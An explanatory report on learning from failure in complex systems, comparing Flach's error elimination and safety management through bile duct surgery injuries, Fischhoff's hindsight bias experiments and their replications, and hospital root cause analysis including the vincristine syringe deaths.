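# Error elimination and safety management: learning from failure by hindsight or by foresight

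## What are the two strategies, and where does the distinction come from?

Error elimination and safety management are two strategies for making a complex system, such as a hospital, an airline or a chemical plant, safer. Error elimination means reconstructing past failures, identifying their causes and removing them. Safety management means trying to anticipate the constraints that shape future risk and make them visible to decision-makers. These constraints are the physical, economic and organisational limits on what anyone can do safely. The psychologist John Flach named the two strategies in 2003, in a short commentary on medical error. His "safety management" differs from the "safety management system" of aviation rules, a formal set of procedures that airlines must maintain.

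### A misread bile duct

*For Those Condemned to Live in the Future* (Flach, 2003) quotes a surgeon on a laparoscopic cholecystectomy that went wrong. In this operation, a surgeon removes the gallbladder through small cuts while watching a camera image. A short side branch, the cystic duct, connects the gallbladder to the main duct that carries bile from the liver to the gut. The main duct is called the common hepatic duct above the junction and the common bile duct below it. The surgeon has to clip and cut the cystic duct and leave the main duct alone.

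In this patient, a large gallstone had moved down and stretched the cystic duct until the duct looked like the neck of the gallbladder. At the junction, the surgeon mistook the common duct for the cystic duct. He clipped and divided it, then burned the hepatic duct behind it with his cautery, a heated instrument used to cut and to stop bleeding. Everything seemed fine until the fifth day after the operation, when the patient came back to the surgeon's office vomiting. The surgeon called it his own error and said he lost sleep over it for several nights.

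He told the story while discussing another case, to explain why he would want a cholangiogram (an X-ray of the bile ducts taken after injecting dye) before clipping anything. The quotation comes from Cynthia Dominguez's 1996 dissertation on how surgeons decide to abandon keyhole surgery and open the abdomen. Flach also studied that decision, with Dominguez and other colleagues, in *The Conversion Decision in Laparoscopic Surgery: Knowing Your Limits and Limiting Your Risks* (2004).

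The surgeon had made the usual mistake. Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, examined the records of 252 injured patients, along with X-rays and 22 videotapes of the original operations. They attributed 97% of the injuries to a visual illusion and 3% to poor technique. In 75% of the cases, the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting that anything was wrong. Such injuries are rare, but the operation is very common. Peregrin (2025), in *Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury*, gives about 3 injuries per 1,000 operations and 750,000 to 1 million operations a year in the United States, which comes to about 2,250 to 3,000 injuries a year.

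An error eliminator would work backwards from the vomiting patient, asking when the surgeon settled on the wrong duct, what he saw just before, what should have warned him, and why he went on. They would also ask whether he took an X-ray and whether anyone had taught him that a stone can widen the cystic duct like this. Each answer points to a possible cause, and each cause suggests a remedy, such as a rule, a course, or an extra line on a checklist. Way and colleagues did much of this work. They found that the errors fall at just two steps of the operation, and they hoped that surgeons who know this will be more watchful at those steps. They did not expect too much from this, noting that in other high-risk occupations extra training has had disappointing and short-lived effects on mistakes that arise from normal human perception.

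A safety manager would care less about what this surgeon did than about what any surgeon faces at that spot. The manager would ask how much a person can see through a camera, without depth vision or the ability to feel the tissue, and how close the hepatic duct is to where the cautery goes. The manager would also ask what could alert a surgeon in time that he is getting close to the duct, and when he should stop and open the abdomen. The remedies that come out of these questions give the surgeon information before the cut. One is a fluorescent dye that lights up the ducts under near-infrared light, which the American nurses' association AORN recommends in *Your Road to Safer Lap Choles* as a way round the illusion. Another is the "critical view of safety". *Perceptual Errors Leading to Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes how the surgeon keeps clearing tissue until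 that view is in place, and only then clips or cuts any tube.

Surgeons have tried remedies from both lists, but the injuries continue. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* puts the rate at 0.3 to 0.7%, three times that of open surgery, despite better training, better imaging and the critical view.

### Flach's commentary

In 2003 the journal *Quality and Safety in Health Care* reprinted a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, followed by Flach's two-page commentary. Fischhoff had found that people rate an outcome as more likely when they know it happened, and that they are largely unaware of this effect. Psychologists now call it hindsight bias.

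Flach writes that most people who worry about error in medicine want to improve the system but disagree about how. The extremes of that disagreement, he says, "might be caricatured" as error elimination and safety management. In his account, the error eliminator relies heavily on hindsight and believes that the system grows steadily safer as the causes of error disappear one by one. The safety manager relies more on foresight, using past experience to understand how the work is changing. This manager tries to anticipate the "functional constraints" that shape the work's opportunities and risks, and looks for the information that would best show those constraints to decision makers.

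The two poles are caricatured, since neither of the books Flach cites for them fits its pole exactly. For error elimination he cites Senders and Moray (1991), *Human Error: Cause, Prediction, and Reduction*. It has a chapter on reducing or eliminating error, but the chapter before that is about predicting error, which is foresight. For safety management he cites Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, which proposes finding the boundaries of safe performance, making them visible, and counteracting the pressures that push people towards them. (Flach's short definition leaves out the pressures.) But its method starts with a close study of past accidents, which is hindsight.

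Flach concludes that hindsight bias can mislead followers of either strategy, but that it does more damage to error elimination, which requires an accurate reconstruction of the past to trace a chain of causes. Flach also suggests, following a later chapter by Fischhoff, that the idea of a cause may itself be a symptom of hindsight, because once we know the ending, the events before it seem to lead there.

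Hindsight bias also affects safety managers, but at a different point. Someone who knows the outcome tends to overrate how noticeable the warning signs were, and so misjudges what the next decision maker will notice. In the bile duct data, Way and colleagues found 60 operations in which the surgeon had taken a cholangiogram as a matter of routine. The X-ray showed the injury in 43 of them, and surgeons read only 9 of those 43 correctly. When surgeons took the X-ray because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. All these patients had injuries, so the figures leave out any operation in which an X-ray prevented one and don't measure how well cholangiography works overall. But they are a problem for a safety manager who counts the X-ray as "making the constraint visible", because surgeons missed most of the injuries that routine X-rays showed.

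Flach prefers safety management, "while fallible", as the best way forward, and he uses the surgeon to argue for it. The surgeon may be judging himself too harshly, since some errors are inevitable in such uncertain work, and he may now be more cautious than the statistics warrant. Flach suspects this caution will make him a safer surgeon, because he thinks human memory is built less to replay the past accurately than to prepare for what comes next. He also thinks a system that errs on the side of caution may be more likely to survive in an uncertain world than one tuned to a particular history.

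Flach's argument is an opinion, and he presents it as one. He does not compare hospitals, count injuries or estimate the burden on patients of the additional X-rays and open operations that come with extra caution. He also seems to move too quickly from Fischhoff's results to the conclusion that nobody can reconstruct the past accurately and that any approach that depends on doing so must fail. Fischhoff found that people who had been told of an outcome gave it a probability about 11 percentage points higher on average. An investigator with a bias of that size can still establish that the surgeon cut the common duct.

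Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on memory. Way and colleagues could determine from videotapes which duct the surgeon cut, but not what he should have noticed, and they describe the clues on the tapes as subtle and as visible "in hindsight". Flach's objection is therefore strongest against judgements about what people should have seen, and much weaker against accounts of what happened.

### Causes and constraints

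People on both sides use several terms loosely, and the bile duct case helps to define them. A *complex system* is a set of people, machines, rules and organisations that affect one another in ways no single participant can fully see. Rasmussen and Svedung observe that the people whose decisions contribute to an accident often work in different organisations and have no contact with one another, and that the way their decisions combine becomes visible only through the accident.

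An *incident* is any unwanted event, whether or not it did harm. If an X-ray had stopped the surgeon when he already had the clip in his hand, that would have been a harmless incident, or near miss. An *adverse event* is harm to a patient caused by the care rather than the illness, such as the burned duct. Outside medicine, this is called an accident. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A gallbladder stuck to the common duct, so that it hides the cystic duct, is a hazard even if the surgeon works carefully around it and the patient goes home well.

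An *error* is an action, or a failure to act, that the person did not intend or that takes the work outside acceptable limits. Intention is hard to define here because the surgeon meant to cut the duct in front of him but did not mean to cut the common duct, even though they were the same duct. Way and colleagues therefore sorted errors by the stage at which things went wrong: what the surgeon perceived, what he knew and decided, or what his hands did.

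Flach's preference rests on the remaining distinction, between cause and constraint. Naming a *cause* makes a claim about one past event. "He cut the common duct because a stone had stretched the cystic duct" is about one patient on one day. It also implies that he would have cut in the right place if the cystic duct had been normal, which nobody can test because the operation can't be repeated.

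A *constraint* is a limit that applies to many possible events, including events that never happen. For example, "The hepatic duct lies right behind this spot, so heat here can burn it" applies to many operations, and a surgeon can check it even when nothing goes wrong.

An investigator who derives a remedy from a cause has to assume that the same cause will recur. Rasmussen and Svedung warn that improvements based on a single accident will very likely be ad hoc, and they ask for a set of accidents to generalise from. They also think that the root cause investigators name is often a normal variation in somebody's work that happened to come last before the accident.

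Constraints also have a weakness, because an operating theatre has more of them than a surgeon can attend to. Often a past injury shows which ones matter. The surgeon in Flach's commentary reconstructed the chain of causes behind one such injury in hindsight, with the risks of bias that this brings. He took a constraint from it into the next operation: where the anatomy is unclear, do not clip before you have a picture.

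### Evidence and remedy

Flach's labels combine two choices that people can make separately. The first is whether to take evidence from past events, or from what could happen and the current system. The second is whether to remedy a problem by removing a cause or by helping people stay within a limit. Flach pairs hindsight with removing causes and foresight with managing limits, but gallbladder surgery offers examples of all four combinations.

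| | Removing causes | Managing limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Backward-looking evidence** | Way and colleagues trace 252 injuries to errors at two steps, and try to reduce those errors by teaching surgeons about them. | After injuring one patient, a surgeon wants an X-ray of the ducts before he clips anything in a doubtful case. |
| **Forward-looking evidence** | Before a hospital first uses a new instrument, a team lists how each step could fail and redesigns the worst steps. | During the operation, the dye that AORN recommends lights up this patient's ducts before the surgeon cuts. |

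The team with the new instrument is using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method of listing in advance how each step of a process can fail and ranking the failures. Like error eliminators, the team removes causes, but it relies much less on hindsight because it has no past injury to reconstruct.

Rasmussen and Svedung, Flach's own example of safety management, rely heavily on backward-looking evidence. One of their tools is the AcciMap, a chart of the decisions behind a single accident, from the roadside up to the government. They drew one for a tanker truck that spilled oil into a ditch connected to a town's drinking water. The chart is meant to identify everyone who could have changed the course of events by deciding differently, so that those people can have better information next time. Rasmussen and Svedung say outright that it is not meant to be a truthful record of the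 facts.

The warning about hindsight bias therefore applies to the upper row of the table, whichever remedy people choose, so it is not an argument against removing causes as such. Flach's case for constraints concerns the columns and needs separate support.

How useful the upper row is depends on how often things go wrong. Rasmussen and Svedung distinguish three situations. Where small accidents are frequent, as with ordinary workplace injuries, managers can use statistics on past accidents to guide safety work. For larger, less frequent accidents, such as hotel fires, air crashes and train collisions, safety has improved through design changes that address the causes of the latest disaster. For rare, very large accidents, such as one at a new kind of chemical plant, designers cannot wait for accident data to accumulate and have to predict the risk from models of the process. Bile duct injuries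 occur in a few per thousand operations, so investigators have plenty of past cases to study.

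## How far does knowing the outcome distort our view of the past?

An investigator of a bile duct injury knows from the start that the surgeon cut the wrong duct. Flach thinks this knowledge undermines the investigation. He bases that view on the paper his commentary accompanied, in which Fischhoff reported three experiments with students at two Israeli universities. The experiments support a narrower conclusion than Flach's.

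### Fischhoff's three experiments

In the first experiment, students read a description, about 150 words long, of an event they were unlikely to know. The events were a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and the cases of two patients in psychotherapy. Each event came with four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one.

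Fischhoff divided the students at random into five groups. One group read only the description. The other four also read a final sentence that gave one of the four outcomes, a different one for each group, as what had really happened. Only one outcome was true, so three of these groups read a false report. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been given the description, in percentages adding up to 100.

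Students found whichever victory they had read about more likely, British or Gurka, although they all read the same twelve facts. Because false reports had this effect too, it can't be explained merely by true reports helping students see how the real ending followed from the facts. Fischhoff gave two of the four events to two separate sets of students, which made 24 comparisons. Students rated the reported outcome more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

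The largest gain was for the British victory. Students who knew no outcome gave it a 33.8% probability, and students who read that it had happened gave it 57.2%. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the odds rose from 0.51 to 1.34, a factor of about 2.6. Over all 24 comparisons the odds roughly doubled, which would raise a probability of 50% to 67%, or one of 10% to 18%.

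The multiplier tended to be larger for outcomes that had looked unlikely. The probability given to one ending of the Atlanta story rose from 11.2% to 30.6%, which multiplies its odds by 3.5. Accidents usually look unlikely beforehand, so investigators deal with the kind of outcome for which the multiplier tends to be largest. Still, only 2.1% of the students who read a report treated the reported outcome as inevitable by giving it a probability of 100%.

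The students may not have made a mistake, because some revision after an outcome is proper learning, as Fischhoff concedes. He imagines a judge who knows of four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkas won. If the judge hears of another Gurka victory, the count becomes three out of five, and the judge has good reason to put the chance of a Gurka victory above 50%. Similarly, a surgeon who discovers that a stone can stretch the cystic duct should think the accident more likely than he did before. People show the bias when they don't realise how much an event has changed their view of the world, which is how *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) defines it.

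Fischhoff's other two experiments tested for that failure. He gave new students the same descriptions and reports. In the second experiment, he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. In the third, he asked them to guess the answers of other students who didn't know it. In both tasks, the right answer is what uninformed students actually said, even if the new students had learned something from the outcome.

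| Experiment | What students who knew an outcome had to estimate | Reported outcomes that gained | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How likely each outcome had been | 24 of 24 | 10.8 |
| 2 | What they would have said without knowing | 13 of 16 | 9.2 |
| 3 | What uninformed students had said | 14 of 16 | 8.7 |

Trying to ignore the outcome therefore removed only one or two points of the effect, and Fischhoff could not distinguish even that improvement from chance. Results for individual cases varied widely around the averages. In the second experiment, the gains were about 13 or 14 points for the two psychotherapy cases but just over 1 point for the Gurka war. Fischhoff saw no reason for the weak result other than sampling error, which could be large with only 15 to 21 students in each informed group.

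Fischhoff also describes a study of how people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, he and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. If an investigator asks a surgeon what he expected at the time, the answer may well be biased in the same way.

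### Which facts look important

The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the description was to the outcome. One fact about the Gurka war was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who didn't know the outcome rated it 4.28. Those who read that the British won rated it 5.78, presumably because the officers' new caution helps to explain the eventual victory. Those who read that the Gurkas won rated it 4.11.

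Students in the second experiment, who were supposed to ignore the outcome, showed the same pattern. Those who had read of a British victory believed they would have recognised the importance of the officers' caution even without knowing the outcome, while those who had read of a Gurka victory believed they would have dismissed it.

Investigators have more reason to worry about this finding than about the shift in probabilities. They seldom estimate the probability of an accident, but they always have to choose which facts to report and which of those to call warnings. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the American surprise at Pearl Harbor. She wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", while before it the signal is obscure and could mean several things.

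Hindsight also affects how people judge pictures. *Hindsight Bias*, an overview of the field by Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), describes experiments in which people watched a blurred image slowly become sharp. Once they knew what it showed, they thought they had been able to recognise it much earlier than they really had. Way and colleagues judged that the routine X-rays from the bile duct operations, which surgeons mostly misread, showed the injury, but they already knew that every patient had one. Some of the X-rays may have been harder to read in the operating theatre than they look in the file.

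### Has the finding held up?

Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many settings since 1975. But there have been few direct replications of Fischhoff's own experiments, and their results conflict. FORRT, a network that promotes open and reproducible research, lists one successful attempt and two failed ones in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, its entry for his paper in an online atlas of replications.

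Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the successful attempt in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*. They repeated Fischhoff's second experiment very closely, with 890 participants, and found a mean effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that about 73% of the informed group is above the uninformed group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The share in Fischhoff's first experiment was similar, at slightly over 70%.

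Seda and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and also looked for a link with symptoms of depression. They found no such link, and no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. When they pooled all their comparisons, they got a small effect in the expected direction, d = 0.12. The printed interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided around that estimate and may contain a misprint. If the lower end is really below zero, the result is compatible with no effect.

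The other recorded failure, Pinto (2024), may not be separate evidence. FORRT quotes a sentence from it that is nearly identical to one in the abstract by Seda and colleagues. Pinto and Seda are probably the same person. *Inaction Inertia Effect* (Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different bias, has a co-author listed in one place as Leonardo Restani Seda Pinto and in another as Leonardo Seda. The two failures may well be two versions of one study. That would leave one success and one failure, and the success had about twice as many participants.

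Sample size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. If the 431 Brazilians were spread evenly over Fischhoff's five conditions, each group had about 86 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.60 almost every time, but an effect of 0.12 only about one time in eight. So Seda and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect, but they should have detected one as large as Chen and colleagues found. The translation, the population or the way people took part may help explain the different results.

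The wider literature suggests that the average effect is modest. Blank and colleagues list two meta-analyses, from 1991 and 2004. The 1991 meta-analysis found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, which is roughly d = 0.35 and lies between the results of the two replications. It estimated that the bias might change the decisions of at most 7 to 27% of people, and possibly none, depending on how familiar the task is and what people learn about the outcome. It also found that trivia questions can produce unusually large effects, so quiz experiments are a poor guide to hospital review meetings.

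### Judging the likelihood and judging the decision

Hindsight bias distorts judgments of how likely or foreseeable something was, while outcome bias distorts judgments of how good a decision was. People judge the same decision more harshly when it ended badly. Someone who says that Flach's surgeon "should have realised that a stone had stretched the duct" may be showing hindsight bias. Someone who calls it careless to clip without an X-ray, but wouldn't have called it careless if the clip had landed on the right duct, is showing outcome bias. A reviewer can have one bias without the other. For example, a reviewer might know how rare such injuries are and accept that the surgeon had no special warning, but still blame him more because the patient suffered.

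Writers on safety often treat hindsight bias and outcome bias as the same thing. Woods and Cook (1999), in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, describe what they call the typical study of hindsight bias, in which two groups judge the same behaviour. One group is told that it ended badly, and the other that it ended well or without consequence. The group told of the bad outcome consistently finds more fault with the people involved. This report calls that outcome bias, because the judges are rating conduct. Caplan, Posner and Cheney brought this kind of comparison into medicine in 1991, when they asked anaesthetists to judge identical care with different outcomes.

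Outcome bias can also be partly reasonable. If a case file is incomplete, a bad result is some evidence that the doctor missed something the file doesn't mention. This justification is weak in these experiments, where both groups see the same behaviour and only the outcome differs.

In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) observed doctors discussing a case before and after learning how it ended. They ran focus groups in the north-west of England and North Wales, using a case adapted from a published investigation into a homicide. Each group first discussed the patient's risk and treatment. Halfway through, the researchers revealed one of three endings: the patient killed someone, the patient died by suicide, or nothing bad happened.

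The doctors mostly kept to the treatment plan they had favoured, but they read the case differently once they knew the outcome. Those who learned of a homicide picked out passages about risk to others in the patient's letter that they had paid less attention to before. This is Fischhoff's relevance effect, in professionals reading a realistic document. Those who learned that nothing bad had happened saw the original plan far more favourably, which is outcome bias. These preliminary results come from a sample of ten, without a statistical test, so they show that doctors can change their reading of a case while recommending the same treatment, but not how common or how large either effect is among doctors.

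### Can reviewers correct for it?

Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it. Woods and Cook report that the effect appears even when people hear in advance that knowing the outcome may influence their judgment. Blank and colleagues say that warnings have had limited success, or have worked only with fairly artificial trivia questions.

Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently has sometimes worked better. One of Fischhoff's explanations for the bias would account for this. Someone who knows the ending may reason backwards from it, like a person solving a maze from the exit, who never sees the wrong turns that looked open from the entrance. Imagining other endings makes the reviewer consider some of those turns. But Blank and colleagues add that researchers typically have to work hard to reduce the bias by much.

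Researchers have also hoped that writing down predictions beforehand would reduce hindsight bias. Blank and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study that Rubin describes in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. They asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results now seemed. Those who had registered their plans in advance gave much the same answers as those who hadn't (correlation −0.01). The researchers concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The study can't show that written forecasts are useless, because participants had chosen whether to register and the study didn't measure what they expected before they saw their results. An investigator with a dated forecast can read what someone expected instead of asking them to remember.

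Another measure is to hide the ending from the reviewer, as Hadjioannou and colleagues did for the first half of each discussion. This only partly works, because reviewers can guess. Before they learned the ending, the doctors in the focus groups had already identified a potential for significant harm, particularly to others. Perhaps the case was alarming, but the researchers had also asked them to talk about risk. A reviewer gets the same kind of hint when a file comes from a hospital's incident department. The hospital could make guessing harder by mixing in files of patients who did well.

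### Does the bias doom error elimination?

Flach's argument has two steps: nobody can reconstruct the past accurately, so any approach that depends on doing so is "doomed to fail".

Fischhoff's students all read the same short description and differed in how they weighed it. They never had to find out what happened, so the results cast no doubt on what a flight recorder or a videotape can establish about the order of events. The results do show that good records won't cure the bias. The students had, in effect, a clean and complete log of twelve entries, and they still disagreed about which entries mattered, depending on the ending they had read.

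To find out which entries mattered, an investigator needs cases that ended differently. Suppose a review concludes that a surgeon ignored an unusually wide duct. The investigator can check how often surgeons see a duct that looks just as wide and finish the operation without harm. If they routinely do, the width was a much weaker warning than it seems in the file. Way and colleagues could not make this check for the clues on their tapes, because every patient they studied had an injury. An error eliminator can collect the uneventful cases, though it takes extra work.

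The second step is also too strong, because a remedy can work even if the investigator misjudges how foreseeable the accident was. Even if Flach's surgeon judged himself too harshly, he could still be right that a stone had stretched the duct and that an X-ray before clipping would help next time.

Hindsight bias does more damage when it ends the inquiry early. Woods and Cook argue that the usual verdict after an accident is "human error", and that learning stops once an organisation accepts it. If the right choice looks obvious in hindsight, the only thing left to explain seems to be why this person failed to make it. Root cause analysis, a structured investigation that ends in causes and recommended actions, is meant to continue past that point. Fischhoff also worries that people who feel they knew it all along are not surprised by the event, so they have little reason to change their mistaken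 beliefs.

It is much less clear how often either happens in practice. Four years after Flach's commentary, Blank and colleagues found "surprisingly little research" on how hindsight bias affects learning from experience. Some researchers they cite think the bias is a by-product of healthy learning, in which people update what they know and forget what they used to think. If that is right, a strong hindsight bias could be a sign that someone has learned a lot from an accident. Supporting Flach's prediction of failure would require evidence that biased investigators choose worse remedies, and Fischhoff's experiments don't test remedies.

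Looking to the future doesn't remove the problem either. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment on judgements about what will happen next. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists it as another successful replication, with 608 participants and a mean effect of d = 0.40. People can sometimes use this tendency well, as in a pre-mortem, where a team imagines that its plan has already failed and looks for the reasons.

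## How are causes found and removed, and does harm then fall?

Hospitals have practised error elimination on a large scale for about thirty years. Their main tool is root cause analysis (RCA). *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis* recounts how they adopted it from engineering in the 1990s. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has required an RCA after the most serious incidents since 1997. Researchers can therefore check what teams recommended in thousands of finished investigations, but it is harder to check whether fewer patients were harmed afterwards.

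### From incident report to action plan

An RCA usually starts with a staff member's incident report, which the hospital checks against a list of events it has to investigate. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) describes the list for Hong Kong's public hospitals. The list covers "sentinel events", such as surgery on the wrong patient, an instrument left inside the body or an inpatient's suicide. It also covers medication errors and patient mix-ups that could have caused death or permanent harm, even if they didn't.

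Most incident reports never lead to a full investigation. *Experience feedback committees* (François, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2018) describes the committees that review incidents in the departments of a large French hospital. In one year they reviewed 1,707 events, carried out 91 analyses and decided on 206 corrective actions.

After a serious event, the hospital appoints a small team. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes an American teaching hospital where a typical team had six to eight members, including a quality officer and senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved. The team met once or twice, usually interviewed those present at the event, and finished within 30 to 60 days. Teams begin by putting the events in order. The Victorian Department of Health in Australia, for example, expects the final report to contain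 an "event map" and a chart linking causes to effects.

The team then asks why each step happened, and asks why again about each answer. Investigators call this technique the five whys. Deaths from the cancer drug vincristine show how it works. Doctors give vincristine into a vein, but many of the same patients also get another drug, such as methotrexate, into the fluid around the spinal cord. The Joint Commission (2023) warns that vincristine in that fluid destroys the nervous system outwards from the injection site and is nearly always fatal. Suppose a doctor has injected it there. The team asks why, and learns that she thought the syringe held methotrexate. They ask why she thought so, and learn that the two syringes looked alike and lay side by side. They ask why the syringes were together, and learn that the pharmacy had sent them to the ward that way. They also ask why nothing stopped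 her at the last moment, and find that the spinal needle accepts any standard syringe.

Each answer is a contributory factor. Kwok and colleagues sort these factors into nine kinds: patient, staff, task, communication, equipment, work environment, organisation, training and team. The investigating team identifies the factors it considers root causes, an average of 2.4 per report in Hong Kong, and recommends actions to address them. To follow up on these actions, Hong Kong's head office meets each hospital's representatives every six months to ask about progress.

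Teams have many tools for finding causes but hardly any for choosing remedies. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, reviewed 11 studies of hospital investigations. Nine named root cause analysis as the investigation method, but none named a specific method for getting from causes to recommendations.

### Slices of cheese

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the usual picture of how contributory factors combine. An organisation protects people with several layers of defence, like slices of cheese in a row. A warning label is one slice, and a second nurse who checks the drug is another. Every slice has holes, so each defence sometimes fails, but an error reaches the patient only when the holes line up.

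People make active errors while working directly with a patient or machine. Latent errors are hidden in the way the hospital runs, perhaps for years. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a guide on the US government's patient safety website, says that the ultimate goal of root cause analysis is to eliminate latent errors.

Latent problems matter because they can weaken all of a hospital's defences at once. If a ward has four defences, each fails one time in ten, and they fail independently, then all four fail together one time in 10,000. But suppose that on one day in a hundred the ward is so short of staff that each defence fails half the time. On those days, all four fail together one time in 16. Averaged over all days, the risk is about 7 in 10,000, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the short-staffed days. Retraining whoever made the last error would leave most of that risk in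 place.

The PSNet guide describes a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. The RCA listed 17 errors. For instance, the cardiology department's scheduling system identified patients by name rather than by record number, and a junior neurosurgeon who suspected a mistake did not challenge the cardiologists because they were at a delicate point in the procedure. An inquiry seeking someone to blame might have stopped at the nurse who sent the patient without a signed consent form.

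Without a comparison with uneventful days, it is hard to know which of the seventeen errors mattered. PSNet makes the related complaint that the word "cause" draws attention to particular holes and away from how the layers relate to one another.

### Where the questions stop

A chain of whys has no natural end, and the method has no rule for choosing which answer is the root cause. In the vincristine case, a team could stop at "the doctor misread the syringe" and retrain her, or go on to "the needle accepts any syringe" and look for a different needle. It could also go further and ask why manufacturers settled on one fitting for everything.

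Investigation teams tend to stop looking for causes when they reach something they know how to fix. Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, cite earlier research on mental health services in which recommendations were based on what was possible rather than what was needed. Kellogg and colleagues give the example of an operation in which the surgical team left a sponge inside the patient. The investigators confirmed that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence", attributed the failure to human error, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings.

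The most common root cause in Hong Kong's reports, 152 out of 504, was that staff had violated a policy or guideline. In safety research, a violation means a deliberate departure from the rules, but Kwok and colleagues found many reports in which the staff member had forgotten a step or not been aware of the situation, and the panel had not asked why. Blame can also cut an inquiry short. In *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong*, Peerally and Dixon-Woods discuss a transplant case in which everyone involved had already decided that the anaesthetist was at fault. The hospital dismissed the anaesthetist and changed nothing else.

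A search for errors can also stop because it finds none. At Kellogg's hospital, one of the four permitted verdicts was "standard of care met, no action needed", and the teams proposed solutions in only 106 of 302 RCAs. Some of the other cases may have been unavoidable complications. But a patient can be harmed even when everyone meets the accepted standard, and if nothing is changed, the hazard remains for the next patient.

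It is reasonable to stop searching for causes at one that can be fixed, because people can only act on causes they can change. But which causes are fixable depends on who is investigating. A ward manager can book a training session this week but cannot redesign a needle.

### Strong and weak actions

Safety engineers have long ranked remedies by how little they depend on human attention. Designing the hazard out is best, putting a physical guard in front of it is second best, and warning people about it is worst. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital network for veterans, turned this ranking into a scale for RCA recommendations. Kwok and colleagues applied a version of the scale to all 214 reports that Hong Kong's public hospitals completed on serious incidents between October 2016 and September 2018.

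| Grade | Examples | Recommendations in Hong Kong (total 760) |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Standardise equipment or a process, remove unnecessary steps, fit a device that blocks the wrong action | 18 (2%) |
| **Medium** | Revise a guideline, audit the work, change software, add a checklist | 116 (15%) |
| **Weak** | Train staff, study the problem further, issue a new procedure, add warnings or double checks | 626 (82%) |

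Training and education made up 466 of the 760. Another 104 were proposals for further study, which may be sensible but does not protect anyone while it is under way.

Other hospitals do much the same. Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable*, graded the 1,137 recommendations from all 227 RCAs of sentinel events in the public hospitals of Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. Lea and colleagues report that only a small number were strong. In their own review, Lea and colleagues collected 4,579 recommendations and rated 223 as strong, which is 5% of the total and 7% of those that fitted the scale. More than half of the recommendations in the review came from the studies from Hong Kong, Victoria and Kellogg's hospital, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

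A grade is a prediction of how well an action will work, not a measurement of how well it did. The boundaries between grades are also debatable. On the Hong Kong scale, writing a new procedure is weak, revising an old guideline is medium, and standardising a process is strong, but all three may amount to a document that staff have to follow. Ten of the 18 strong recommendations were for standardisation. The two main reviewers agreed reasonably well on the grades (kappa 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't show that they were right about what the actions will do.

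### What stopped the vincristine deaths?

Vincristine is a rough test of the scale, because hospitals tried weak actions for decades before trying a strong one. The first known death from a spinal injection of the drug happened in the United States in 1968. By 2007 the medical literature had recorded 17 American cases and 49 elsewhere, according to *Inadvertent intrathecal vincristine administration causes fatalities*.

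Pharmacies sent vincristine out with explicit warnings that it kills if it enters the spine, but the Joint Commission notes that the label doesn't always go with the drug when staff draw it into a syringe. Some pharmacies also put the syringe in an outer wrap with the same warning. Relias Media's *Joint Commission issues alert on vincristine administration* points out that a health worker can take the wrap off, and the doctor may then overlook the label underneath. Oncology Nursing News' *Just Bag It Campaign Promotes Safe Vincristine Administration* reports that accidental spinal injections continued despite several stickers and wraps, and cites a count of 125 deaths.

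An RCA of any one death could have produced a long list of causes. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American charity, noted mislabelled syringes, spinal and intravenous drugs in the same room, inexperienced staff, treatment outside normal hours and missing double checks. But the vincristine was in a syringe in all the reported cases, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. ISMP therefore recommended diluting it in a minibag, a small bag of fluid that drips into a vein. The bag holds 25 millilitres for a child or 50 for an adult, which is too much to inject into the spine, and its shape also makes it awkward to try. This makes the mistake hard to make even when a doctor is tired and skips the double check.

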